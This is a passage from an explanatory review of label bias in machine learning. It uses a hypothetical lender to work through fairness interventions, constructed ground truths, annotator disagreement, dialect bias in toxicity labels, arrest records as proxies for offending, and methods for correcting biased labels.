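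A developer can sometimes estimate the strength of label bias from a small sample that has both biased and unbiased labels. Adriaensen and colleagues had such a sample of students, with both exam results and other people's biased guesses about who would pass. They treated the exam results as correct and set aside any injustice that might have affected the results. A lender facing history (c) has no such sample, because nobody has repayment records from a world without redlining. It would have to base its estimate of 80 percent on history, economics and a judgement about what justice requires.

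Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton make a broader criticism in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020). Many fairness methods start from a description of a just world, measure how far the actual world departs from it, and are designed to reduce the difference. Political philosophers call this approach ideal theory and have long argued over it. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that a naive version of it leads to misguided interventions, because it ignores how the injustice arose, who is responsible for correcting it, and what effects the intervention will have.

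For instance, a just world might have equal approval rates. The lender could achieve them by refusing 200 people in group A who would have repaid, leaving 600 approvals in each group. The measured distance from the ideal would fall to zero, but nobody in group B would be better off. Causal methods avoid part of this criticism because they model how the gap arose. But a forecast of repayment in a just world still gives the lender no information about how a loan will affect a borrower in the actual world.

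### What 200 more loans would do

If a lender with perfect predictions raised group B's approvals from 600 to 800 to match group A's, all 200 extra borrowers would default. At the earlier figures of $200 earned on each repaid loan and $600 lost on each default, the extra loans would cost the lender $120,000, which is all it earns from group B's other 600 loans.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues, examines how such lending affects borrowers by tracking people's credit scores through one round of loans. In simulations using American credit data from 2003, Liu and colleagues assume that repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Applying the same figures to group B gives the following results, where the average covers all 1,000 people.

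| Loans to group B | Repay | Default | Lender's profit | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 0 | $120,000 | +45 points |
| 800 | 600 | 200 | $0 | +15 points |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | −$120,000 | −15 points |

With 800 loans, group B's average score still rises, but by less than with 600. Liu and colleagues call this smaller gain relative harm, and they call a fall in the average, which happens with 1,000 loans, active harm. The 200 additional borrowers each lose 150 points and will find it harder to get their next loan. Alvarez and colleagues cite this research as an example of how fairness methods can leave protected groups worse off.

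The results are less discouraging when the lender cannot predict perfectly. A loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two in three, but this lender requires at least three in four. On average, a loan to someone with a 70 percent chance would raise their score by 7.5 points and cost the lender $40. A lender that maximises profit refuses these applicants, though lending to them would help group B. Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal approval rates, or equal approval rates among people who would repay, can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The result depends on how the scores are distributed and on how much the lender and its borrowers gain or lose.

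These figures do not measure everything that matters to borrowers. Liu and colleagues assumed how many points credit scores would rise or fall, and a credit score is only a rough guide to how well someone is doing. A person who defaults may have used the money to keep a job or pay for medical care. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias in effect measure departures from profit maximisation, and that researchers should study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. By that standard, neither the lender's $120,000 loss nor the history of redlining is enough to settle whether the 200 loans are a good idea.

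The effect on borrowers also matters to the moral arguments. Hellman's objection applies only if the refusal leaves the victim worse off, so a lender does not compound the injustice by refusing a loan that would ruin the borrower. The argument from patterned inequality is similarly limited, because many defaults in group B could confirm the stereotypes that Eidelson wants to break.

### Changing the loan or repairing the harm

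Supporters of the view can reply that the lender has more options than refusing a loan or making one that fails. If some of the 400 defaulters would have repaid on easier terms, such as being allowed to miss a payment after a bad month, the lender could lend to them without harming them. It would need a trial to find out how many, because its existing records cover only the old terms. Easier terms may also cost more to offer, though possibly less than $600 per borrower.

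Another reply is to address the injustice directly. Zajko favours redistribution, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing an algorithm. In the savings example, suppose a public programme gave 400 of the people with low savings enough money to bring their savings to what they would have been without redlining. If savings themselves explain the difference in repayment, their chance of repaying would rise from 40 to 90 percent, and about 200 more of them would repay. The lender could keep its accurate model and its cut-off, and the labels would change because people's circumstances had changed. If savings are only correlated with something else that explains the difference, such as steady work, the money would help less with repayment. It might still be owed as compensation, though by the governments and banks responsible for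 redlining rather than by a lender that had no part in it.

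## The view that every ground truth is constructed

The label "repaid" is taken as given in the dispute over history (c), but someone at the lender had to decide what counts as repaying. Suppose a borrower must clear the loan within 90 days of the last due date, and that 20 of the 200 people in group A labelled "not repaid", and 100 of the 400 in group B, paid in full a few months later. If the lender counts these late payers as having repaid, the base rates become 82 and 70 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, even though nobody has corrected an error and group B is no richer. Researchers in science and technology studies, a field that observes how scientists and engineers work, argue that all labels depend on choices like this one.

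### How a laboratory makes a ground truth

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows three computer scientists at a European laboratory as they build an algorithm for saliency detection, the task of finding the parts of a photograph that first catch the eye. People disagree about what those parts are, so for years the field had no agreed labels for ordinary photographs. Tie Liu and colleagues produced some in 2007 by narrowing the problem to finding one salient object per picture. They picked out 20,840 photographs that seemed to contain just one, and three workers drew a rectangle around it in each. Liu's team kept the roughly 13,000 photographs on which the rectangles overlapped by more than 80 percent. Researchers who later tested their algorithms on this dataset were therefore using one from which Liu's team had already removed most of the disagreement.

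The laboratory wanted an algorithm that could handle cluttered pictures and faces, and rank what it found by importance. No existing dataset tested for these abilities, so the team made a new one. They chose 800 photographs, 632 of them with faces. One member suggested leaving out a picture of basketball players, since workers might mark the players' faces because they recognised them. Thirty crowd workers drew rectangles on the photographs, at a cost of about $950, and the researchers spent a week tracing exact outlines by hand. A conference rejected the resulting paper. Jaton concludes that an algorithm can be seen as a way of retrieving outputs that people designed beforehand, as well as a way of solving a given problem.

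Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, calls this work "ground-truthing" and divides it into defining the problem, assembling the data and making the labels. The lender defined its problem as predicting repayment, assembled files on past borrowers, and labelled them with the 90-day rule. Even "unsupervised" algorithms, which learn without labels, depend on ground-truthing. All four papers on such algorithms that Jaton examined, which were finalists for a best-paper award in 2019, used labelled datasets to show that their methods worked.

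Kang applies a similar analysis to software that evaluates voices. One system analyses a job candidate's voice to predict "employee fit", or how well the candidate would suit a team. Its developer must assume that fit is stable enough to record, that some existing record captures it, and that it can be heard in a voice. Kang concludes that the system is not feasible. Tracing such assumptions does not by itself address power or what is at stake for the candidate. Kang therefore adds a table for judging whether a machine can learn something and how much depends on the result.

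### Different choices, different labels

Högberg and colleagues group the choices behind a dataset into four decisions. The examples in the table apply them to the lender.

| Decision | For the lender |
|---|---|
| Where, when and whom to observe | Only people who received loans |
| What to record about them | Income and credit history, but not rent payments |
| Who defines the categories | A credit department that sets the 90-day rule |
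| Who assigns the labels | Clerks, or software that reads payment records |

Högberg and colleagues' clearest example of a choice of categories comes from Mars. Researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74 percent accurate. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which was 92 percent accurate. The second model may be no better at recognising terrain, because confusing two types of sand no longer counts as an error when both are labelled "sand". Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of labels is right in itself. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which distinctions matter and how much accuracy they need.

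Such choices can last for decades. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were slow. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that only work on digits at the smaller size. In medical imaging, undocumented processing made one set of public scans artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance fell by 47 percent on newly collected scans.

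Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. The lender could do this with little extra work by training one model on labels from the 90-day rule and another on labels that count late payers as having repaid, then checking which applicants get different decisions.

### Who has power over the labels

The people who make these decisions are often not the people the labels describe. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring themes in 346 papers on annotation, the work of labelling data by hand. They selected these from 30,897 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at seven conferences on machine learning, language, human-computer interaction and AI ethics, using a keyword search, a check of titles and abstracts, and a full reading.

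Annotators may have good reason to hide what they think. In studies of workers in the global South, the threat of not being paid led people to set aside their own judgement and guess "what the requester wants". Some of the agreement among their labels may therefore come from obedience. Miceli (2022), in *Whose Truth?*, a dissertation on outsourcing companies that produce training data, describes similar conditions. The workers have insecure jobs and face constant surveillance, and their employers keep them apart from the rest of the development process.

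Other people never get to label anything. According to Munir and colleagues, most annotation tools are hard to use on a phone, and about 60 percent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. Annotators also increasingly check labels a model suggested instead of writing their own, and they are more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing.

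The review is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Of the 346 papers, 187 came from two conferences on human-computer interaction. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference with far more papers than any of the others, supplied 18 after a stricter keyword search. The search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which favour papers that already criticise standard practice. The reviewers also passed a paper at the abstract stage if two of the three agreed. This was a sensible way to screen 3,043 abstracts, but they criticise the same kind of vote when it is used in annotation.

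### Dialect and toxicity labels

An early case of unequal labelling involves African American English, a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for toxic language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

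Models trained on these labels learned the pattern. In the smaller collection, a model flagged 46.3 percent of the African American English tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of such tweets in white-aligned English. These false positive rates are calculated as if the workers' labels were correct. If the workers also labelled harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, the real rate for the dialect is probably higher.

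Sap and colleagues then asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5 percent of the time. The rate fell to 33.1 percent when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The words were the same, so the text alone did not determine the label. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

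Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse more often in African American English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and those who were more conservative considered African American English more toxic. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside a group rated content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than the group's members did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic.

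Telling annotators about dialect is also an uncertain remedy. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that it can encourage their prejudices. Better labels may not be enough either. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that models can exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse even when every label is correct.

### What a majority vote removes

Datasets usually contain one label per item, so when annotators disagree, developers often take a majority vote. Suppose ten people, eight from a majority group and two from a minority, label 100 comments as offensive or not. Twenty of the comments are greetings in the minority's dialect.

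| Comments | Majority annotators who say "offensive" | Minority annotators who say "offensive" | Label by majority vote | Share of all ten who say "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 insults | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | Offensive | 100% |
| 40 ordinary remarks | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 | Not offensive | 0% |
| 20 greetings in dialect | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | Offensive | 80% |

The finished dataset labels 60 comments offensive, as it would if all ten people had agreed. A model that judges like the majority scores 100 percent on it, while one that judges like the minority scores 80 percent, as do the two minority annotators. If a platform removes them for disagreeing too often, the remaining annotators agree perfectly and the data look better. Munir and colleagues criticise standard measures of agreement because they improve when dissenting annotators are removed.

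### Keeping the disagreement

The developer could instead keep all the labels and average them. The greetings then have a label of 0.8 instead of 1, and a model trained with squared loss learns to predict 0.8 for similar comments. A human moderator who sees that score knows that people disagree. But a platform that automatically deletes everything above 0.5 will still delete the greetings. The score also depends on whom the developer recruited, and would be 0.5 with five annotators from each group.

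Another approach is to model the annotators. In a method called jury learning, a developer trains a model to predict how different people would label a comment, then chooses whose predicted votes to count. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which changing the jury's make-up changed 14 percent of toxicity classifications. In the example, a jury of seven people from the minority and five from the majority would reverse the label on the 20 greetings and keep the labels on the other 80 comments. Jury learning makes the choice of judges explicit, but someone still has to choose them.

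Some researchers let the people who know the language best decide the labels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) studied emotion labels for tweets, including tweets in African American English. Its annotators often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers took their reference labels only from annotators who belonged to the community. They still used the most common answer, so a minority within the community could be outvoted.

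*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, objects that comparing insiders with outsiders treats all insiders as if they thought alike. Munir and colleagues also prefer choosing annotators for their experience rather than their demographic category, and discussing difficult cases rather than voting on them. They cite research on content from conflict zones in which annotators disagreed on up to 71 percent of potential hate speech before local experts discussed it.

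### Preference labels for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they collect preference labels. An annotator reads two answers to a request and marks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b as

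P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the reward. If eight in ten annotators prefer a, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Munir and colleagues list this formula among the methods that preserve disagreement, since a larger majority produces a larger difference. But a language model that simply maximises reward will always give answer a, even to people who would prefer b.

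The choice of annotators can therefore affect everyone who uses the model. Högberg and colleagues point to an early example from 2022, when OpenAI's researchers trained a version of GPT-3 on preference labels from 40 contractors. The researchers warned that this group was "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" the model would affect. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were on average 4 percent less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and often gave those texts lower scores.

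Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. Munir and colleagues warn that new models will then learn from the judgements of older ones, leaving little room for people to disagree. They cite evidence that automated judges tend to favour managers and decision-makers over the people harmed.

### Better labels and plain mistakes

Labels can depend on human choices without all being equally good. Högberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement comes from inattention or lack of expertise. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), an annotator who worked without detailed criteria found African American English hard to understand and rated their own confidence at 2 out of 5. Two others, who had criteria and five hours of training, rated theirs at 4.5 and 4. These are only a few people's ratings of their own work, but an annotator who cannot understand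 a dialect is not really offering a different interpretation of it.

Keeping individual labels can help a developer find mistakes. Suppose the two dissenters in the example are careless, and each mislabels 20 of the 100 comments at random. They will also match the majority vote on 80 percent of the comments. But they will agree with each other on only about 68 comments (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), whereas the two minority annotators agree on all 100. If the developer keeps only the majority label, nobody can tell these cases apart. Still, agreement doesn't prove that annotators are right, because they can share a prejudice or a misunderstanding.

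Högberg and colleagues also consider the objection that ground truth datasets are the best available representations of natural facts, and reply that other choices would have led to different labels. This is true, but it does not support the contrast in their title between a "human construction" and an "objective truth". The same patch of Mars can have one correct label in the 14-class scheme and another in the five-class scheme, but what is on the ground does not depend on which scheme people chose. Similarly, the lender's rule on whether a payment 100 days late counts does not change whether the money arrived. In history (b), where the lender lost payment records, labels are wrong under either rule.

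Högberg and colleagues judge labels by how reliable they are in a particular context. This works well for a Mars rover, which everyone wants to land safely. It is less helpful when people dispute the purpose. For example, a predatory lender might label borrowers by how much they will pay in late fees, and the label could suit its business perfectly.

### On what ground is a label unjust?

If no label is more correct than any other, critics need some other reason to call one unjust. Sap and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that tweets in one dialect are not inherently more toxic, on average, than tweets in another. They concede in a footnote that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about offensive language. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* likewise assumes that a toxic label is a mistake if the annotator would not have given it knowing the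 dialect. Both papers rely on the judgement of better-informed people, so their criticism fits the view that labels are measurements at least as well as the view that they are constructions.

Munir and colleagues reply that for subjective tasks the correct label is a distribution of people's experiences. Yet they say that people with direct experience of a subject label it more accurately than paid crowd workers, a claim that requires a standard of accuracy. A full distribution would also include views they would not want to preserve. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. These annotators may be sincere and consistent, so a developer who wants to discount their labels needs a reason beyond respect for diverse opinions.

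Jaton looks for an answer in how developers make their choices. Following the philosopher William James, Jaton locates morality in moments of doubt about a choice with real consequences. Jaton proposes a graph that counts the doubts a team recorded and explored about its problem, data and labels, with more doubts meaning a more moral project. But a team could record 40 doubts about dialect, keep its majority vote, and score higher than a team that hired people who spoke the dialect. Jaton acknowledges that nobody has tested the graphs and that readers would need to check the underlying records to see whether the doubts were serious. Those records would show how carefully the team had thought, but readers would still need another standard to judge whether it chose well.

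A stronger reply is that the process itself can be unjust. It is wrong to withhold someone's pay for an honest answer, whatever the correct label is, and a community can reasonably object if nobody consulted it about how to label its own speech. This criticism applies most clearly to labels that record people's judgements, and has less force in history (c), where the labels record payments. The lender could let people in group B help decide when a late payment counts, and they might persuade it to drop the 90-day rule. The gap would then fall from 20 points to 12, but 300 people in the group would still not have repaid.

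## Whether data can reveal biased labels, and what correcting them does to accuracy

A lender that has lost the payment records of 200 people, as in history (b), may well not know it. Its file lists 600 of the 1,000 people in group B as having repaid, and the file would look the same if that were the true number.

Suppose the lender's system never records a repayment that did not happen. Let p be the share of group B who really repay, and s the share of those repayments that the system records. The share with the label "repaid" is then

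p × s = 0.6

A real repayment rate p of 0.6 with perfect recording (s = 1) fits this equation, and so does a rate of 0.8 with 75 percent of repayments recorded (s = 0.75). Any p from 0.6 to 1 fits with a suitable s. In statistical terms, p and s are not identified, meaning that different values produce the same data. A million more files from the same system would give a more precise estimate of the product of p and s but would not separate the two. If the system also marks some defaulters as having repaid, p could be below 0.6. For example, if it recorded every real repayment but also marked one defaulter in ten as having repaid, p would be about 0.56.

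### What an assumption adds to the records

Details about the borrowers help only if the lender assumes something about them. In the earlier savings example, 360 of the 400 people in group B with high savings have the label "repaid", as do 240 of the 600 with low savings. The table shows these records under four assumptions.

| Assumption | People in group B who really repaid |
|---|---|
| The system records no false repayments | 600 to 1,000 |
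| It also loses the same share of group B's payments at every level of savings | 600 to 667 |
| People with equal savings repay at the same rate in both groups, and group A's records are correct | 600 |
| Both groups repay at the same rate overall, and group A's records are correct | 800 |

The second row follows from the labels of people with high savings. Since 90 percent of them are labeled "repaid", the system must have recorded at least 90 percent of their repayments. If it recorded repayments at the same rate for everyone in group B, at most 667 people in the group repaid (600 / 0.9). So if the lender did lose 200 records, at least 160 of them belonged to people with low savings. This could happen if, for example, those people paid in cash at a branch that lost its receipts.

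The last two assumptions each treat the groups as equal in some respect, yet their answers differ by 200 people. The last is a version of what Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". The lender's 2,000 files don't show which assumption is true.

The lender could check the labels by asking 100 of the 400 people in group B labeled "not repaid" for their old bank statements. In history (b), about 50 of them could prove that they had paid, and in histories (a) and (c) none could. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) describes a medical version of this check, which Tjandra and Wiens proposed in 2023. A clinician checks the recorded diagnoses against a small set of patients' charts, and an algorithm uses the mistakes to learn where errors occur in the rest of the data.

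### Arrests compared with other evidence

Courts have no direct record of whether someone committed a crime, so researchers compare police records with whatever other evidence of behaviour they can find. The results vary widely by offence.

Speeding offers the most direct comparison because a phone can record how fast someone drives. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses about 19 million location readings from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket, and they paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. In the equation, the groups had about the same p but a different s.

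The sample has weaknesses. According to Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), it contained only about 1,400 tickets, and Lyft drivers have a particular reason to avoid being ticketed. The researchers also estimated drivers' race with a model. They conclude that some officers are prejudiced, because minority drivers did not have more accidents or reoffend more often. That inference is disputable, but tickets are a skewed measure of speeding whatever the officers' motives. An insurer that sets premiums by tickets will charge minority drivers more for the same driving.

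To check whether drug arrests are biased labels, researchers mostly rely on surveys, and the result depends on which survey question they use. Mayson compared rates of marijuana use, which are similar for black and white Americans, with arrest rates, which are not. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* finds that black respondents made up 13 percent of people who had used cannabis in the past year, but accounted for 23 percent of the drug arrests that users reported and 24 percent of the purchases. Arrests may therefore be a fair measure of who buys cannabis but a poor measure of who uses it. It is uncertain whether they measure buying fairly, since some research suggests that black buyers more often buy outdoors, where police can see them.

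Researchers can also survey people about their own offences. *Race, ethnicity, and structural variations in youth risk of arrest* (2015) uses a national survey that has followed young Americans since 1997. Police were more likely to arrest black youths than white youths who reported similar behaviour, and the difference was larger in mostly non-black communities. The difference between Hispanic and white youths was not statistically significant. Such comparisons assume that all groups report their offences equally honestly.

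The evidence for using arrests as labels is strongest for violent crime. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, Beck (2021) compared FBI arrest figures with a national survey in which victims describe their attackers. Black people were 35 percent of the offenders in violent incidents that victims had reported to the police, and 33 percent of the people arrested. Black and white people's shares of arrests for rape, robbery and aggravated assault did not differ significantly from their shares of offenders. Hispanic people were 12 percent of the offenders in serious incidents reported to the police but 21 percent of arrests, although victims do not always know an attacker's ethnicity.

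Totals can match even when some offences are more likely than others to lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3.5 million single-victim, single-offender violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Police arrested 56 percent of the white offenders and 42 percent of the black offenders.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
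|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Most of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the identified offenders were black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had about half of Tennessee's incidents with a black offender and only 5 percent of those with a white offender, so the statewide arrest rates for the two groups differ by 20 points.

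Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes against black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out unreported crimes and do not show which arrests were wrongful.

The racial difference in these arrest rates runs in the opposite direction from the one in the speeding tickets. A developer who assumed that police records always exaggerate offending by black people, and adjusted the labels to compensate, might improve a model of traffic offences but worsen a model of robbery. The type of crime also affects the chance of arrest at least as much as race does. Police arrested only about a quarter of the people who committed rape, so a tool that predicts rearrest will badly understate how likely they are to offend again.

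### How much error would change the result

An analyst can calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to change a conclusion, even without knowing how many are wrong. In group B, the lender's model that gives everyone a score of 0.9 or 0.4 approves 40 people labeled "not repaid" and refuses 240 labeled "repaid", so its false negative rate according to the records is 40 percent.

Now suppose that 200 of the people labeled "not repaid" actually repaid. The model approves at most 40 of them, so it refuses at least 160. It therefore refuses between 400 and 440 of the 800 people who really repaid, which is a false negative rate of 50 to 55 percent. The rate in group A is 10 percent, so the gap between the groups is wider than it appears in the records. The real false positive rate in group B could be from zero to 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the records.

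In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) apply this reasoning to risk scores in criminal justice. They call people who reoffend without a recorded arrest "hidden recidivists". To simplify the main analysis, they assume no false arrests and complete records for black defendants, so all the hidden recidivists in the analysis are white.

In the COMPAS data, Black and white defendants would reoffend at the same rate if 12 percent of the white defendants were hidden recidivists. For most ways of distributing these people among the scores, the disparities in error rates that ProPublica found would grow, even though Chouldechova's identity allows an imperfect tool to have equal error rates when base rates are equal. If most of the hidden recidivists had low scores, for instance, COMPAS missed even more white reoffenders than ProPublica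 counted.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is fragile. It could fail if only 4 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, meaning people whose reoffending was not recorded. In a test that compares the groups at each score from 1 to 10, 20 hidden recidivists would be enough if they all had a score of 8. If the number who can share a score is limited, it would take 30.

A finding of bias can be overturned just as easily. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But if 6.9 percent of the white offenders who reoffended were not arrested for it, the tool could be perfectly calibrated to reoffending, and correcting it to match rearrest data would introduce a bias.

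These calculations find the arrangement of errors that changes the result most easily, which may be an unlikely one. They also depend on which group has the hidden offenders. For drug crimes, it is plausible that more of them are white. The 16-state figures on assault and robbery suggest the reverse, at least for incidents that police know about. The method can also allow for hidden recidivists in both groups, but the user still has to decide how many.

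### Correction methods and what they assume

A correction algorithm must also overcome the identification problem, which it does by building in an assumption like those in the earlier table.

One option is to assume that the true labels satisfy some condition of fairness, as Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum do in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2020). They suppose that someone started with unbiased labels and changed them as little as possible while introducing a bias. If so, a developer can correct for the bias without changing any labels, by giving some training examples more weight than others. The algorithm trains a model, measures how far it departs from the fairness condition, adjusts the weights and repeats.

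Suppose the lender requires equal average scores and adjusts only group B. To raise the group's average score from 0.6 to 0.8, it has to count each person labeled "repaid" about 3.3 times as much as each person labeled "not repaid". This raises the score from 0.40 to 0.69 for people with low savings and from 0.90 to 0.97 for people with high savings.

In history (b), between 67 and 73 percent of the people with low savings actually repaid, depending on whose records the lender lost, so the corrected score of 0.69 is about right. In history (c), only 40 percent of them repaid, so the same score is far too high. The algorithm gives the same score in both cases because it has the same data. Sulaiman and Roy's method has a similar limitation. It changes labels partly to make the share of positive labels more equal across groups, which is an improvement only if the real shares are equal.

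A second approach assumes something about how the errors arose. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2020) that equal opportunity, a standard fairness constraint, can sometimes lead to the most accurate possible model even when the training labels are biased. Equal opportunity requires the model to approve the same share of positively labelled people in each group.

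If the lender's system loses a quarter of group B's repayments at random, the 600 people still labeled "repaid" are a random sample of the 800 who really repaid. A model that approves 90 percent of the 600 will therefore approve about 90 percent of the 800. This means the faulty labels give about the same measure of equal opportunity as the true ones, but not the same error count. The theorem also requires that the groups really have equal base rates and that the errors are not too severe. The random-loss assumption fails for the lender, because the figures for people with high savings show that the system cannot have lost a quarter of everyone's payments.

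Jialu Wang, Yang Liu and Caleb Levy consider errors in both directions in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020). If the labels are equally unreliable in both groups, a model with equal error rates on the labels also approves the same share of truly positive people in each group. If the labels are less reliable for one group, a model can have equal error rates on the labels but unequal error rates on the true outcomes. This is a serious problem for developers, who usually turn to fairness constraints such as equal error rates because they suspect that one group's labels are worse.

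*Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, assumes less about the size of the errors. It assumes only that the labels were originally correct and that noise then changed them at rates that depend on the group. Because the developer does not know the exact process, the method selects the model that does best in the worst case. It does this by minimising the error on the recorded labels minus a correction, for which the paper derives a formula. In experiments on partly artificial data, the resulting models were more accurate and fairer on the unbiased labels than models trained without the correction.

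Preparing for the worst case still requires assuming some limit on what could have happened. Suppose the lender must choose between a model that copies its records and one that also approves the 200 people whose payments it may have lost. The first model makes 200 mistakes if the records are wrong, and the second makes 200 if they are right. Because the worst cases are equal, the lender can choose between the models only if it has some idea of how reliable its record-keeping is.

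*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) includes a model of diabetes risk whose labels are diagnoses. People without health insurance see doctors less often, so the model assumes that their illness has to be more severe before anyone diagnoses it. The diagnoses alone do not show how much more severe, so the researchers take that information from public health studies of how common diabetes is. Where no such studies exist, they recommend trying a range of values to see how much the predictions change.

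With enough outside knowledge, this approach can be better than leaving out a misleading feature. For example, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest leaving out a defendant's neighbourhood. The model could instead keep the neighbourhood and adjust for how heavily police patrol it, but someone would have to know the level of patrolling and the share of offences there that lead to an arrest.

### Two tests with errors of known size

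Researchers cannot tell whether a correction worked unless they know the right answers, so they usually start with labels they treat as correct, add errors, and see whether the method recovers the originals. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) uses this design and warns that the results need careful interpretation, because nobody can determine what the unbiased labels would have been. Two studies from 2026 have the same limitation, but they show what can go wrong when a developer has only the faulty labels.

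Parikh and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of faces, with outlines separating the parts of each image. They shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. They then trained models and measured how well the predicted outlines overlapped with the resulting labels and with the original outlines.

| Women with shrunken outlines | Gap between men and women, by the faulty labels | Gap by the original outlines |
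|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

A developer with only the faulty labels would think the model had become slightly fairer, when the real gap had tripled. This is probably because the model starts to copy the errors once they are common enough. When half the women's outlines are too small, the model still draws many correctly, and these count as errors when scored against the faulty labels. When three-quarters are too small, it learns to draw small outlines for women, which score well against those labels. Fairness constraints did not help. With half the women's outlines shrunken, the real gap was 5.5 points without a constraint and 5.6 to 5.8 points with one.

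The study also tested a way to find such errors without the original outlines. It trained a model on part of the data, applied it to the rest, and flagged as a suspected error every point where the model confidently predicted a different label. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from zero to 50 percent, the rate of suspected errors rose from 3.1 to 15.0 percent for women and stayed near 3 percent for men. The method also correctly indicated that the outlines were too small rather than too large.

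Data can sometimes reveal biased labels if enough correct labels remain to make the errors detectable. When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the warning became weaker because the model had learned the error and its predictions no longer differed from the altered outlines. A high rate of disagreement between predictions and labels also doesn't always mean the labels are biased. In a set of skin photographs, the audit flagged 27.2 percent of those showing darker skin and 13.9 percent of those showing lighter skin before the researchers had changed anything. Some of that difference may arise because the photographs of darker skin are harder to read.

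One repair teaches a model how the outlines differ between groups, then has it draw every outline in the style of the group with better labels. When every woman's outline had been shrunk, this cut the real gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. The repair works only if the developer knows which group has the better labels. If all the groups' labels are biased, the repaired model will be biased too.

In the second study, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same average from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

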